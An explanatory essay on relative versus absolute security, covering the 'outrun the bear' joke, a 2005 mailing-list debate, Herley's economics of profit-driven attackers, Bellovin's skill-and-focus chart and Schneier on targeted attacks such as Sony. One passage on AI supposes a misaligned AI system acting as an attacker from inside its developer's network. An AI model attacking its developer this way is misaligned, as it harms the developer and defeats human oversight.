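# Opportunistic and targeted attackers: when being safer than your neighbours stops protecting you

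## Two kinds of attacker and the story of the bear

Computer security specialists sort attackers by what they want as well as by how skilled they are. An opportunistic attacker will accept any victim and chooses by ease and profit. A thief who wants credit card numbers, for example, steals them from whichever shop has the weakest website. A targeted attacker wants a particular victim or asset and will not accept a substitute. Being better protected than the shop next door may be enough to send the opportunistic thief there, but it does not deter an attacker who is targeting your shop.

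Most of the thinking on this comes from ordinary crime and hacking. The companies that build the most capable AI models now face a version of the same problem, because they own things that a rival or a government might want from them in particular.

### The joke and its moral

Security people like to explain this with a joke. In *Modern Fable*, a thread on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, John Baker gives the standard text from a book of quotations. Two hikers look out of their tent and see a large, hungry bear. One starts putting on his running shoes. The other tells him that nobody can outrun a bear. The first replies that he only has to outrun his friend.

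In the same thread, O'Toole (2011) traced a version of the joke to *A Kentucky Chronicle*, a 1906 book whose narrator confesses to a captain that he had doubted he could outrun the bear but had no doubt he could outrun the captain.

SecurityWeek's *Bears, Hikers and Security Analogies* gives the joke's usual moral for companies, which is that your security only has to be better than the next company's, because the attacker, like the bear, will go for the easier target. SC Media's *APTs* calls this conventional wisdom in the security world and gives the example of a homeowner who feels safer because he has bars on his windows and his neighbour doesn't.

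In the USC Digital Folklore Archives' *Meaning Behind The Proverb "I Don't Have to Outrun The Bear"*, a father explains that outrunning the other hiker works because a bear that gets one man won't keep running to get the other. The slower hiker protects the faster one by filling the bear up. If the bear is still hungry, the running shoes give the faster hiker only a few more minutes.

### The argument of June 2005

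In June 2005 MasterCard reported that thieves might have taken more than 40 million card numbers. The suspected theft was traced to CardSystems Solutions, which processed transactions for merchants and banks. The news started a thread titled *Transitive Trust* on Firewall Wizards, a mailing list about network defence. The discussion turned to two-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity, such as a one-time code, in addition to a password. Marcus Ranum wrote that it worked only because it was harder to get round than a password. Once everyone had it, he predicted, criminals would fill their toolkits with malware that hijacked a session after the user had logged in.

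Jeffrey Behm replied that not everyone had it, so it could work for now: "You don't gotta outrun the bear, just the guy next to you."

That is purely relative security. Behm's second factor protects him because other people lack one. As they add one, he loses that protection, even though his own system hasn't changed. Just as only one hiker can be the faster one, not everyone can have relative security at once.

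The replies came within hours. Ranum wrote that this strategy had "gotten us where we are today". He said it worked as long as the number of bears stayed constant, the bears did not suddenly speed up, and they chose rationally whom to chase, and he thought the next generation of malware would break all three conditions. Adam Shostack said it would work until the bears got machine guns. Paul Robertson pointed out that it requires either a single bear or enough time to get away while the other runner is being finished off. Malware that spreads by itself and hits addresses more or less at random meets neither condition.

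Paul Melson made the most concrete objection. A real bear can maul only one runner at a time, but he had "screens and screens" of alert data showing a single electronic bear chasing and mauling thousands at once. He argued that the most you could hope for from beating your neighbours was to avoid being hit at the same time and in the same way as they were. Behm answered that the electronic bear still attacks one target at a time, but much more efficiently. He may be right about the mechanics, but the joke still fails because the faster hiker is safe only if the bear stops after one meal, and a program that copies itself from machine to machine need not stop after one victim.

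Behm had a better defence. He never claimed that the approach was fail-safe, and he conceded that with enough bears and few enough targets everyone gets attacked. He wanted to be as hard a target as he could afford, and he pointed out that in 2005 there were still plenty of "honey-soaked" victims who had not taken the easy precautions. His approach is a sensible way to spend a limited budget when many other people are careless. Melson agreed that doing something beats doing nothing, and that two-factor login was worth the expense for some organisations, including his own.

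Two of the other objections still hold. Jim Richards, a security officer at the Wisconsin Department of Transportation, observed that the bear will be far more persistent when the runner is coated in honey, or in credit card information. Kevin Sheldrake noted that outrunning the others may save your own systems but not the data about you that other organisations hold. He pictured a runner who has left his babies with various aunts and grandparents, some of them slow. A cardholder in the CardSystems case was in that position, because taking care with his own computer did not protect the copy of his card number held by a processor.

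Relative security can fail against opportunistic attackers too, and most of the exchange was not about targeted ones. A worm (a program that spreads by itself) that tries every address on the internet is purely opportunistic, but your neighbour's weakness doesn't protect you from it, because it can attack you both. It hits any machine that has the hole it exploits. Being safer than your neighbour therefore protects you only if the attacker doesn't care which victim he gets and is also short of something, such as time, staff or appetite, so that taking one victim means leaving another alone.

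The joke also fails if the bear wants one hiker in particular, and only Richards came near to saying so. The breach behind the thread may have been such a case. On the day it was announced, Bellovin (2005), in *the mother of all credit card data thefts*, wrote that a script planted at CardSystems had looked for certain kinds of transactions, and that this was "a targeted attack by a sophisticated adversary" and not the usual carelessness. That was an outsider's first-day judgement, so it is weak evidence. Still, it is a little odd that a breach of this sort started a discussion about outrunning the next man, since probably few other companies had 40 million card numbers to steal.

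### What the terms mean

Relative security is the protection you get from being a less attractive target than others. Absolute security is protection measured against what the attacker can and will spend, regardless of the other targets. Schneier (2011), in *Advanced Persistent Threat (APT)*, associated relative security with ordinary criminals and absolute security with attackers who want you in particular. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, has analysed the economics of attackers who have to make a profit.

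The word "absolute" is slightly misleading because people take it to mean "perfect", and perfect security does not exist. Suppose a firm's secret formula is worth one million dollars to a competitor, and stealing it would cost the competitor two million. The firm has enough absolute security against that competitor. It might have far too little against a government with a hundred times the budget, or against a former partner willing to lose money to ruin the firm. Absolute security still depends on a comparison, but with the attacker's means and motives instead of the neighbours' defences.

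The two standards also give different points at which you can stop spending. An opportunist who can't attack everyone compares the profit he would make from you with what he could make from the next most attractive target. You can stop once you are the less profitable of the two, which may happen very early if your neighbours are careless. A targeted attacker won't accept another target, so you have to make the attack cost more than he is able or willing to pay, and your neighbours' carelessness doesn't reduce the amount you need to spend.

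Official guidance makes much the same distinction. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes un-targeted attacks as ones in which attackers go after as many devices, services or users as possible without caring who the victims are. In a targeted attack they single out your organisation, because they have a specific interest in it or because somebody has paid them to. An attack is targeted if no other victim will do, whatever anyone feels about the victim. A hired hacker, like the card thief, may care only about the money, but he won't earn it by attacking a firm his client didn't name.

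The Centre advises every organisation connected to the internet to assume that un-targeted attacks will reach it, and to consider separately whether anyone would target it in particular. The SecurityWeek columnist offers a guess that about 80 percent of what companies see on their alert screens is opportunistic or only moderately determined, and that the rest comes from attackers who will not give up.

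### Skill and focus

An attacker's skill is separate from how much they want a particular victim, although the opportunist has so far sounded like a petty thief and the targeted attacker like a spy. Many people confuse the two, and it misleads them. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, separated them in a simple chart on 10 January 2012. *Types of Attack* (Bellovin, 2012) plots the attacker's skill on the vertical axis. The horizontal axis shows how much the attacker is after a particular victim, which Bellovin later labelled the degree of focus.

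The bottom left corner is for attackers with little skill and little focus, whom Bellovin calls joy hackers. An example is a teenager who downloads a break-in tool and tries it on any machine within reach. Ordinary precautions generally keep such attackers out.

At the top left are skilled attackers who don't mind whom they hit. Bellovin's example is someone who writes a new worm, perhaps one that exploits a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. Someone who wants thousands of hijacked computers to send spam has no reason to care whose they are. Bellovin recommends the usual technical measures against this group, such as installing patches and switching off services nobody needs. In later lecture slides, *Thinking Security*, Bellovin (2015) calls these attackers quite dangerous but adds, as in the bear joke, that "if you're good enough, they'll switch targets".

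The bottom right corner holds people of modest ability who have one victim in mind. He called them "targetiers", borrowing an old word. A typical example is a sacked employee who still remembers how the payroll system works. Such people research the victim and tailor the attack, and sometimes they can walk up to the building. Staff training and sound procedures help more against them than gadgets do.

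The top right is the advanced persistent threat (APT), the security industry's term for a highly skilled attacker who keeps at one victim. The best are national intelligence agencies, which might be after a particular ministry's email. Bellovin wrote in 2012 that defending against these attackers takes patches, education, process, luck and, he joked, perhaps the entrails of a virgin artichoke.

Bellovin uses the labels more narrowly than the definitions above. He calls only the skilled attackers on the left "opportunistic" and only the unskilled ones on the right "targeted". It is simpler to call all attackers on the left opportunistic and all those on the right targeted, whatever their skill.

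A case from the 2015 slides shows how far a clumsy attacker can get by concentrating on one target. After a family called the police about a neighbour's behaviour, he spent weeks cracking their Wi-Fi password, broke into their computers and tried to frame them for a string of crimes, including child pornography and threatening the Vice President. The family had set up their defences with opportunists in mind. Someone looking for free Wi-Fi would presumably have found the network locked and tried the next house, but the neighbour was after this family in particular and had the time to keep trying.

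Bellovin compares this case with Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuge plant. The Iranians knew that serious adversaries were after the plant, and they relied on an air gap, keeping its network physically separate from the internet. Unlike the family, who misjudged their attacker's focus, the Iranians judged the focus correctly but underestimated the attackers' power.

Some attackers have the opposite combination, great resources and no particular victim. WannaCry, the malicious software that spread around the world in 2017, hit people whom nobody had picked out, though a state may have been behind it. The British and American governments blamed North Korea, and Computer Weekly's *Uncontrolled cyber attacks on UK cyber defenders' radar* reported that the head of the UK's cyber security centre cited it as a case of attackers losing control.

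Focusing on one target also gives an attacker advantages that skill does not. Bellovin considers how well a firewall, the filter between an organisation's network and the outside, works against each of his four classes of attacker. He judges that it still provides a lot of protection against joy hackers and some against skilled opportunists, but little against targetiers, who are often already inside or come in through a business partner's connection. By his account, a mediocre attacker who knows your company may get past a firewall that slows down a much better one who doesn't. These are an expert's judgements from a lecture, unsupported by measurements, but the mechanism is clear enough.

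You also can't tell the two kinds of attacker apart by how crude an attack looks. According to the NCSC, attackers of every level of ability often start with tools that anyone can download. A clumsy phishing email might come from someone who will soon move on, or it might be the first and easiest attempt by an agency that will keep trying.

### What this has to do with AI, and where people disagree

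A trained AI model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called its weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without having paid to train it, so an outsider might want to steal them. A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could itself be the attacker, working from inside the developer's network.

People who accept all the definitions above can still disagree about how much to rely on relative security. One dispute is whether criminals move on when a target gets harder, give up, or come back to the same target with better tools. Another is about AI's effect on targeted attacks. Picking out individuals used to take hours of work per victim, which kept most people safe from it, and people disagree about whether AI has made that work quick enough for an attacker to target everyone individually. A third dispute is whether thieves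 who want an AI developer's models, or a misaligned system the developer itself built, would ever settle for a different victim.

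## The case that being a worse prospect than others is enough

Cormac Herley's case for relative security starts from the fact that most people are careless with their computers, yet most of them come to no harm in any given year. He argues that criminals who want money have to choose their victims, and that most people are not worth attacking.

### Why isn't everyone hacked every day?

Textbooks on computer security often begin with one defender, Alice, and one attacker, Mallory, who knows several ways of breaking in and tries them in turn until one works. If Alice blocks nine out of ten, he gets in by the tenth, so she has to block them all. This is the reasoning behind the saying that security is only as good as its weakest link.

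Herley argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that the textbook picture may be right for some people but can't be right for everyone, because there are too few Mallorys for two billion Alices, his figure for the number of people using the internet. Even if the world had two million cybercriminals, about a third as many as it has software developers, users would outnumber attackers a thousand to one.

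The view that attackers exploit every weak link also fits badly with what happens to careless people. In *When does Targeting make sense for an attacker?*, Herley asks, "Why isn't everyone hacked every day?" Florêncio and Herley, in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), cite a survey in which 90 percent of users shared a password across several accounts and 14 percent had never changed their banking password. Yet estimates put the share of users who had an account hijacked in a year below 5 percent. That share should be far higher if attackers exploited every weak link.

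The question matters to anyone with a limited budget. If only complete protection works, you have no basis for preferring one partial precaution to another. Herley admits that nobody quite believes protection must be complete. A popular textbook, for example, recommends protecting things to a degree consistent with their value. He objects that you can't tell from such advice which attacks you may ignore, and he thinks you can work that out from the attacker's costs and income.

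### What the attacker has to earn

For an attacker who wants money, Herley writes the condition for a worthwhile attack as

E{G} − C > 0

where E{G} is the average gain from an attack, counting the failures as well as the successes, and C is the cost. A thief who takes $1,000 from one victim in a hundred gains $10 per attempt on average. If each attempt costs him $15 he is losing money, however easy that one victim was.

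Herley argues that the cost of committing cybercrime matters, though people often treat it as negligible. If attacks cost nothing, he says, criminals would attack everybody all the time, and spam would drown out all other traffic on the internet.

Much of an attacker's cost comes after the break-in. A bank can reverse most transfers once it discovers a fraud, so a thief with a stolen password needs a money mule, a person who accepts the reversible transfer and sends the money on irreversibly, for example by Western Union. A mule can make only one or two transfers before the transactions start to bounce. In Herley's account, thieves run short of mules long before they run short of passwords, which would explain why sellers reportedly ask only fractions of a penny on the dollar for stolen bank credentials. As another sign that such attacks earn little, he notes that the owners of a network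 of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently made $2.7 million from it.

Herley's argument is now partly out of date. He mentioned ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, as a possible strategy that worked best on people without good backups. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) treats it as a popular choice among criminals. Ransomware removes part of the difficulty Herley described, because victims send the money themselves and may pay well for files that nobody else would want. The average gain from a break-in can therefore rise even if people protect themselves as well as they did before.

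How costs grow with the number of victims matters even more to Herley's argument. In a scalable attack, doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost:

C(2N) ≪ 2 × C(N)

Here C(N) is the cost of attacking N people. Bulk phishing is the standard example of a scalable attack, and viruses and worms are scalable too. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010), a report of a talk by Herley, notes that once the attacker has his infrastructure, sending ten million phishing emails costs hardly more than sending five million.

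The cost of a non-scalable attack rises in proportion to the number of victims, C(N) ∝ N. Any attack that needs a person's attention for each victim is non-scalable, such as guessing a password from the victim's favourite football team, finding out which school he went to, or standing close enough to read his screen. Herley observes that most types of attack are non-scalable, even though most of the attacks people see every day are scalable.

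*Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) similarly distinguishes "commodified" attacks from those tailored to a specific target or set of targets, and classes the vast majority as commodified. This supports Herley on how often each kind happens. It doesn't show how much harm each kind does, since one tailored attack can do more damage than a million spam emails.

The same arithmetic protects people who use unpopular software. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* uses a toy model in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim multiplied by the number of victims. An attack on a program with 10,000 users probably costs less to develop than one on a program with ten million, but it doesn't cost a thousand times less, so criminals go for the popular program. The 10,000 users are safer, even if their software is worse, because other people are better prospects. This holds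 at least while customised attacks still take a lot of human work, which AI may be changing.

### Spam against the personal touch

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) compares two criminals, Carl, who runs scalable attacks, and Klara, who puts effort into each victim. Klara works like a targeted attacker, but she is an opportunist because she would happily take the money from someone else.

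Suppose Carl, the opportunistic attacker, runs a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. Assume he just breaks even, so the campaign also cost him $2,800. If Klara, the targeted attacker, spends an hour on each victim and values her time at the minimum wage, she can make 386 attempts for the same money. Carl therefore reaches about 900,000 times as many people as she does.

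Carl can't use her methods either. Each of his emails earns him less than a thousandth of a cent. Even if personal details made an email four and a half times as effective, he could afford to spend only two or three thousandths of a cent adding them, so everything he does has to be fully automatic.

For Klara to do as well as Carl, she has to make up for his reach. Each criminal's reward is N × Y × V, where N is the number of people attacked, Y is the yield (the share of attacks that succeed) and V is the average value taken from a victim. Using n for Klara's non-scalable attack and s for Carl's scalable one, she matches him if

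Yn/Ys ≥ (Ns/Nn) × (Vs/Vn)

If Carl reaches 10,000 times as many people and Klara's victims are worth 1,000 times as much, her yield has to be at least ten times his. If her victims are worth the same as his, it has to be at least 10,000 times his.

Herley thinks it makes no sense for a targeted attacker to compete on yield alone. He cites an experiment in which generic phishing emails fooled 16 percent of people and personalised ones fooled 72 percent. That 4.5-fold improvement is of little use to an attacker whose reach is 100,000 times smaller than an opportunistic attacker's.

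This part of the argument is weaker than it looks. Herley also quotes a yield of 8 in 100 million for spam advertising pharmaceuticals. If Carl's campaign had the same yield, he found about 28 customers at $100 each. Klara would need 28 successes out of 386, or roughly one in fourteen, and a patient swindler might manage that. Herley concedes that yields as low as Carl's leave her a chance. The phishing experiment doesn't show whether she could succeed that often, because it started from a success rate of 16 percent, far higher than any spammer's, which left much less room for improvement.

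Herley's point about competition is better. Carl's kind of attack is easy to copy, so many people do, and the glut of stolen passwords and hijacked computers lowers their value. Carl can respond by attacking more people at almost no extra cost. Klara still has to spend an hour on each victim, while the price of what she steals keeps falling. Herley compares her to a corner shop competing with a chain.

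The attacker can get around this by looking for victims who are worth much more than average. This works only if a few people have a great deal of value and she can tell who they are before she spends her hour. Otherwise, she might as well attack people at random.

The very uneven spread of wealth and fame helps Klara, but it also helps most other people, because very few of them are above average. Herley estimates that fewer than 2 percent of Americans have above-average wealth, since a small number of fortunes pull the average up so far. Klara ignores everyone else, even if their passwords are terrible, because attacking them would lower her return.

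Herley's argument here becomes one about relative security. Klara compares what she would make from a victim with an hour's wages, with what she could make from other victims in that hour, and with what she could make by sending spam instead of targeting individuals. According to Threatpost, Herley told his audience that if she can't match the return on scalable attacks "she should change tactics". You might be the worse prospect because you are careful or because you have nothing she wants.

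### How hard it is to find a good victim

Klara could avoid the trouble of choosing by attacking everybody. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, works out when that would pay. Call a person viable if an attack on him would bring a net profit of G, and suppose that an attack on anyone else wastes its cost, C. If a fraction d of the population is viable, the average attack brings in d × G and loses (1 − d) × C. Attacking everyone is therefore profitable only if

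d > C/(G + C)

When one person in a hundred is a viable target, the profit from a success has to be more than 99 times the cost of an attempt for the attacker to make money overall. That is hard to achieve when each attempt takes hours of work.

So the attacker has to choose whom to attack, and wealth alone doesn't make someone a viable target. Herley points out that anyone can look up the wealthiest people in the world, but attacking them is no sure way to get rich. The attacker needs people whose security he can break and whose money he can then get out, and he can't tell from the outside who meets either condition.

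*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* measures the difficulty of finding viable victims by the ratio T/d, where T is the success rate the attacker needs and d is the density of viable victims. Suppose that 100 users in a million are viable, so d is 1 in 10,000, and that the attacker makes no profit unless at least one attack in 20 succeeds, so T is 1 in 20. If he picks people at random, he will succeed once in 10,000 attempts, so his success rate will be too low by a factor of T/d, or 500.

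He therefore needs a telltale sign, something he can observe cheaply, such as a postcode or an occupation, that is commoner among viable people than among the rest. Say that half of the viable people show the sign. He attacks those 50. To succeed once in every 20 attempts, he can afford 950 failures and no more. But there are 999,900 people who are not viable, so the sign may turn up in only about one in a thousand of them. It has to be roughly 500 times as common among the viable as among everyone else. (Herley's formula is a close approximation, and the exact ratio is 526.)

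In general, the attacker needs

P(sign | viable) ≥ (T/d) × P(sign | not viable)

where the left side is the chance that a viable person shows the sign. The rarer viable people are, the better the sign has to be. Herley calculates that a sign giving a 90 percent chance of picking a viable victim, when one person in a hundred is viable, gives only a 0.09 percent chance when one in 100,000 is. His approximation breaks down at a probability as high as 90 percent, and Bayes' theorem without the shortcut gives nearly 0.9 percent. The attacker who needs one success in 20 goes broke either way.

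Herley uses medical diagnosis as a comparison. Mammograms flag about 94 percent of women who have cancer and 6.5 percent of those who don't, a ratio of about 14.5. The ratio for diagnosing appendicitis is about 7.8. Herley suggests that if doctors with decades of data can't do better than that, a criminal will find it hard to reach a ratio of 500.

This comparison is a bit unfair to the criminal. Doctors want to catch nearly every case, so they accept many false alarms. A criminal doesn't mind missing most victims, so he can improve his ratio by attacking only the people he is surest of. Herley's own analysis allows for this. For one illustrative way of sorting victims, he considers an attacker who needs one success in ten when one person in 100,000 is viable. That attacker can still make a profit, but only by limiting his attacks to people with obvious signs of being viable, which leaves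 more than 99 percent of viable victims alone.

A beginner also has to learn which signs matter by looking at past victims, but he can't find many victims until he knows the signs.

Nigerian scammers send emails promising a share of an enormous African fortune, and most people find them ridiculous. Herley argues that being ridiculous helps the scammer. Sending the emails takes him almost no effort, but each reply means a long correspondence, and that work is wasted if the other person becomes suspicious before paying. A ridiculous story puts off everyone except the most gullible, so the people who reply are mostly worth his time.

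The scam shows how an attacker can use a scalable step to find victims for a non-scalable one. Herley's calculation assumes that the telltale signs are already there to observe. If an attacker can get viable targets to reveal themselves with little effort, being the one viable target among 10,000 people offers much less protection than one would expect from the figure of 500.

### Weak passwords that nobody exploits

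An account with a weak password may still not be worth attacking. Florêncio and Herley consider a woman who keeps $100 in a bank account and uses her dog's name as the password. Suppose that one person in a hundred does this, that a program can find the dog's name online for one person in a hundred, and that it can find the bank username for one in a hundred. The attacker would then get into one account for every million people he researched, and earn $100.

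The attacker may have to share even that, because the trick is so simple that other criminals will try it and get into the same few accounts. If 100 of them do, each can expect a dollar.

Those figures are illustrative. Multiplying them assumes that the three habits are unrelated, but someone who often posts about her dog may also be more likely to use its name as a password. The figure of 100 competitors is also doubtful, since few criminals would bother with something that pays so little. But even a single criminal with no competitors would get only $100 per million people, before the bank's fraud detection stopped some of his transfers.

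The condition for a bulk attack to pay is

(1 − s) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + p_N G_N) > C(N)

where s is the chance that the bank or another service stops the fraud, p₁ is the chance that the first person falls for the attack, G₁ is what the attacker would gain from her, and so on for all N people. The more care people take, the smaller their p. Carl's return therefore depends on the efforts of the whole crowd. If enough people are careful, the attack loses money and nobody carries it out, which also saves the woman with the dog.

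The faster hiker in the joke about the bear is safe because his friend is slow, whereas the careless person here is safe because the others are careful. If many of them had her bad habit, the attack would be worth mounting and she would be among its victims. So everyone can be careless, provided their bad habits differ. Florêncio and Herley conclude that how common a weak practice is matters at least as much as how weak it is.

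Earlier work by Grossklags and colleagues instead modelled an attacker who always gets the least protected people and leaves the rest unharmed. Like the bear that catches the slowest runner, this attacker has to know who is the easiest target. Carl usually doesn't know until he has tried. The usual advice to be a little safer than your neighbour makes most sense when attackers can see the difference, as burglars can with bars on a window. When they can't, extra protection may still stop an attack on you, but it won't stop them from trying.

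Florêncio and Herley do give an example that works just like the joke. Researchers found an elegant way to trick card terminals in Europe into accepting a stolen card without the right PIN. The system handled hundreds of millions of transactions a day, but European shops also accepted American cards, which lacked that protection, so a thief had little reason to go to the trouble. Thieves likewise have little reason to attack PayPal customers who log in with a one-time code when equally valuable accounts have only a password. Jeffrey Behm made this argument about two-factor login on the mailing list in 2005. The argument assumes that thieves choose the easier card, which has to be tested with field evidence.

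### Where Herley says the argument stops

Herley says repeatedly that he is writing about attackers who want money. Florêncio and Herley explicitly exclude attackers who know the victim, those motivated by revenge, jealousy, curiosity or a wish for fame, advanced persistent threats, and anyone who targets only Alice or values what she has above its price. The neighbour who spent weeks breaking into one family's Wi-Fi fits two of these exclusions.

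Even for attackers who do want money, Herley says his argument fails if the gain is infinite or the cost is zero. E{G} − C is then always positive and, as in the textbook model, Alice cannot neglect any defence. He thinks neither condition is ever quite met, because no prize is infinitely valuable and every attack costs something.

A finite gain can also cause trouble. Suppose that one company has a secret worth $50 million to a thief who has a 5 percent chance of stealing it. He can expect to profit if he spends less than $2.5 million on the attempt. The ratio of 500 doesn't apply to him, because it came from having to find 100 viable people in a million, and he already has the company's name and address.

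Florêncio and Herley show that an attacker after a single victim chooses the method with the best chance of success for its cost against her. That method is her weakest link, and even slight weaknesses matter. Carl instead chooses the method that pays best over the whole crowd, so he may never exploit a particular person's worst weakness. The old saying about the weakest link is therefore true for the single victim but mostly false for the crowd. Herley himself calls the textbook model appropriate in high-assurance settings, where failure would be intolerable.

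It is now more plausible that the cost of an attack could approach zero. Herley's non-scalable attacks are expensive because a person has to do research, write messages and keep up a conversation. A program that did these things well would undercut much of his argument, though whether AI already does them well is a separate question.

The case of the journalist Mat Honan shows what we miss if we consider only attackers who want money. Attackers spent several hours getting into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and wiped several of his devices. Honan said he was lucky, because they could have used his email to reach his bank. Herley thinks this is almost certainly wrong, and that anyone trying to make money from the accounts would have been disappointed. Herley is probably right, but the attackers went ahead without any prospect of a decent profit, and Honan still lost his files. The profit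 condition limits what criminals can earn, which may be much less than what their victims lose.

### Whether "most people escape" means that you will

Herley explains why most people escape harm. It doesn't follow that any given person or company is safe.

A user who escapes harm one year can still be harmed the next. If 5 percent of users lost an account each year, and the risk were the same for everyone and independent from year to year, about 40 percent would lose one within ten years. The estimates were below 5 percent, so the true ten-year figure may be lower, but users are still much less likely to get through a decade unharmed than a single year.

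On Herley's account, the risk must also be uneven. If Klara attacks only people who are visibly worth much more than average, most people face a very low risk and a few face a much higher one, even though the average is low. Suppose that attacks like hers hit one user in 10,000 each year, and that all the victims come from the 2 percent who look most valuable. For someone in that group, the yearly risk is one in 200, fifty times the average. The average would therefore be false comfort to someone like a bank's finance director. Herley mentions senior executives of large corporations as likely to be more viable targets for industrial espionage.

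Florêncio and Herley also say their figures come from ordinary internet users rather than businesses. A company has more money than a household and usually makes that public. Value among companies is therefore both concentrated and visible, the two conditions Klara needs.

There is some doubt about how many people escape harm. A criminal can use somebody's computer to send spam without the owner noticing, and consumers rarely have the skill to find out how a theft happened. American banks generally bear the cost of fraudulent transfers, so some of the users who "escaped harm" were robbed and got their money back. Florêncio and Herley include the bank's fraud detection in their model, as the term s, and suggest that improving it may do more good than anything customers can do. If so, some of the expected harm is missing because banks have provided absolute security.

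None of these papers tests Herley's theory against rival explanations. The theory fits the observation that careless people mostly escape harm, but so would good spam filters or a shortage of criminals. His worked examples use round numbers chosen to illustrate his argument. He does establish that having a weakness is different from being attacked, and that a defender who treats every weakness as an emergency will waste most of his effort. That conclusion depends only on the profit condition and a cost per victim that isn't trivial.

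His practical advice is more cautious than "be a worse prospect than others". Everyone has to defend against scalable attacks, he writes, because they reach everyone. People may be able to neglect non-scalable attacks for which viable victims are rare, hard to recognise and hard to make money from, such as spying on someone's screen from nearby. If a group turns out to be a profitable niche, its members, rather than everyone, must spend more on defence. He gives small businesses in the United States as an example of a group that criminals might single out. He adds that such judgements will partly have to wait until the attacks have happened, which is tolerable if each loss is small and the victims can recover.

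A defender can also use the theory to make attacks less profitable. Herley suggests creating fake bank accounts to waste thieves' time, and he notes that people who answer scam emails but will never pay reduce the scammer's return. Both lower the density of viable victims, so the attacker needs better signs to find them. He also mentions shuffling the layout of a computer's memory, so that a break-in that worked on one machine no longer works unchanged on a million others. These measures work on attackers who consider whether an attack is profitable. Herley leaves the question of which targets are most at risk from other attackers to further research.

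## The case that neighbours stop mattering when the attacker wants you

Herley's argument covers criminals who want money and will take it from anyone. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and writer on security, argues that a different standard applies once an attacker has picked a victim.

### Schneier's argument

In his November 2011 post, Schneier wrote that it had taken him a few years to accept "advanced persistent threat" as a useful term. He accepted it because it describes an attacker against whom being more secure than almost everyone else doesn't help. He wrote that when somebody wants to attack you, for whatever reason, "all that matters is whether you're secure enough to keep him out".

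He expected such attackers to be better funded and more patient than criminals, and to try several ways in. Their patience matters a lot. Suppose each attempt on a company has a 5 percent chance of success. An opportunist who fails goes elsewhere, so the company's risk from him stays at 5 percent. An attacker who wants that company and tries once a month has a 46 percent chance of getting in within a year, if the attempts are independent. The company may learn from the failures, which would lower his chances. Dom De Vitto, who commented on the post, thought a failed attempt makes people more alert only for a while, and that the same method may work later.

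O'Gorman (2011) had already complained on the Dailydave security mailing list that most security planning relied on outrunning the next man. He asked, "what do you do when the bear decides you are the pretty one?" He thought very few organisations could withstand a targeted attack by anyone, even a kid at home, and he wondered whether a disgruntled former employee's unemployment cheques counted as funding for an attack.

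Schneier had also drawn the distinction in his book *Secrets and Lies*. A passage in *$3.2 Million Jewelry Store Theft*, on his website, describes art thieves in California who used a chainsaw to cut through the walls of houses that had alarms on their doors and windows. A burglar who just wanted a television might have seen the alarms and tried next door, but these thieves presumably wanted the art in that house, and they were willing to go to more trouble for it.

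Schneier gave his fullest version in *Sony Made It Easy, but Any of Us Could Get Hacked*, an essay he wrote in December 2014 after hackers broke into the film studio Sony Pictures. He sorts attackers by skill and focus, as Bellovin had done, and compares the Sony hackers with those who had broken into Home Depot, a large American retailer. The Home Depot hackers wanted a big database of credit card numbers, and any large retailer's would do. He writes that they would have moved on to an easier target if Home Depot had protected its systems better. The Sony hackers wanted Sony in particular, so its security had to be better than their skills, regardless of how it compared with that of other studios. Schneier thinks companies often fail this test, writing that "we're much better at such relative security than we are at absolute security."

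He offers no evidence that the Home Depot hackers would have moved on, and it would take field studies to find out whether criminals do. His example also shows that being safer than a neighbour helps only if the neighbour has what the attacker wants. If the hackers wanted a large database, better security at Home Depot might have sent them to another large retailer, but not to a corner shop with a weak password.

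### The attack on Sony Pictures

In November 2014, hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace got into Sony's network with the help of malicious emails to employees. According to the FBI's *Update in Sony Investigation*, they made thousands of computers unusable, and Sony had to take its entire network offline. They published unreleased films, salaries and embarrassing emails between executives. They also threatened cinemas that were going to show *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to assassinate the leader of North Korea, and Sony cancelled the planned release.

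In December the FBI blamed the North Korean government. It cited internet addresses the attackers had used and similarities to earlier North Korean malware, and said it was withholding other evidence to protect its sources. Lever (2014), in *Doubts remain on North Korea role in Sony attack*, reported that many specialists didn't believe it. Schneier, in *Did North Korea Really Attack Sony?*, called himself "deeply skeptical" because such clues are easy to fake and misread. He thought the culprits might be North Koreans acting on their own, or hackers who disliked Sony and mentioned the film only after journalists did. He also considered an insider, though he doubted it, and the possibility that the North Korean government had taken over somebody else's break-in.

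Doubts about North Korea's role continued even after the press reported that American spies had been inside its networks (Lemos, 2015, *Doubts Persist Over North Korean Link to Sony Hack Despite NSA Claim*). By September 2015, Schneier had changed his mind and accepted that North Korea was responsible (Schneier, 2015, *Good Article on the Sony Attack*). Three years later, American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, with taking part. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged in Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyberattacks* gives the alleged motive as retaliation for the film, but no court has tested these accusations.

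Schneier's argument doesn't depend much on who attacked Sony, because nearly all the suspects wanted Sony in particular. North Korea objected to its film. Hackers had hated the company since 2005, when it put malicious software on its music CDs, and a former employee might have had a grudge. But Roger Grimes, commenting on the blog copy of the essay, *Lessons from the Sony Hack*, wrote that the original group had asked for money and hadn't mentioned the film. If that is right, the attack may have started as ordinary extortion, and another rich company would have suited the attackers just as well.

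A bigger problem with using Sony as the example is that its security was bad. *Against an Adequately Skilled, Adequately Funded Adversary, Our Defenses Don't Work* (2015), a report of a talk by Schneier, quotes him as calling it "really lousy". He said the company's security chief had left a few months earlier because he had given up trying to do the job well. A thief looking for the easiest studio might therefore have chosen Sony too. The case illustrates Schneier's argument, but a proper test would need a victim much better protected than its neighbours.

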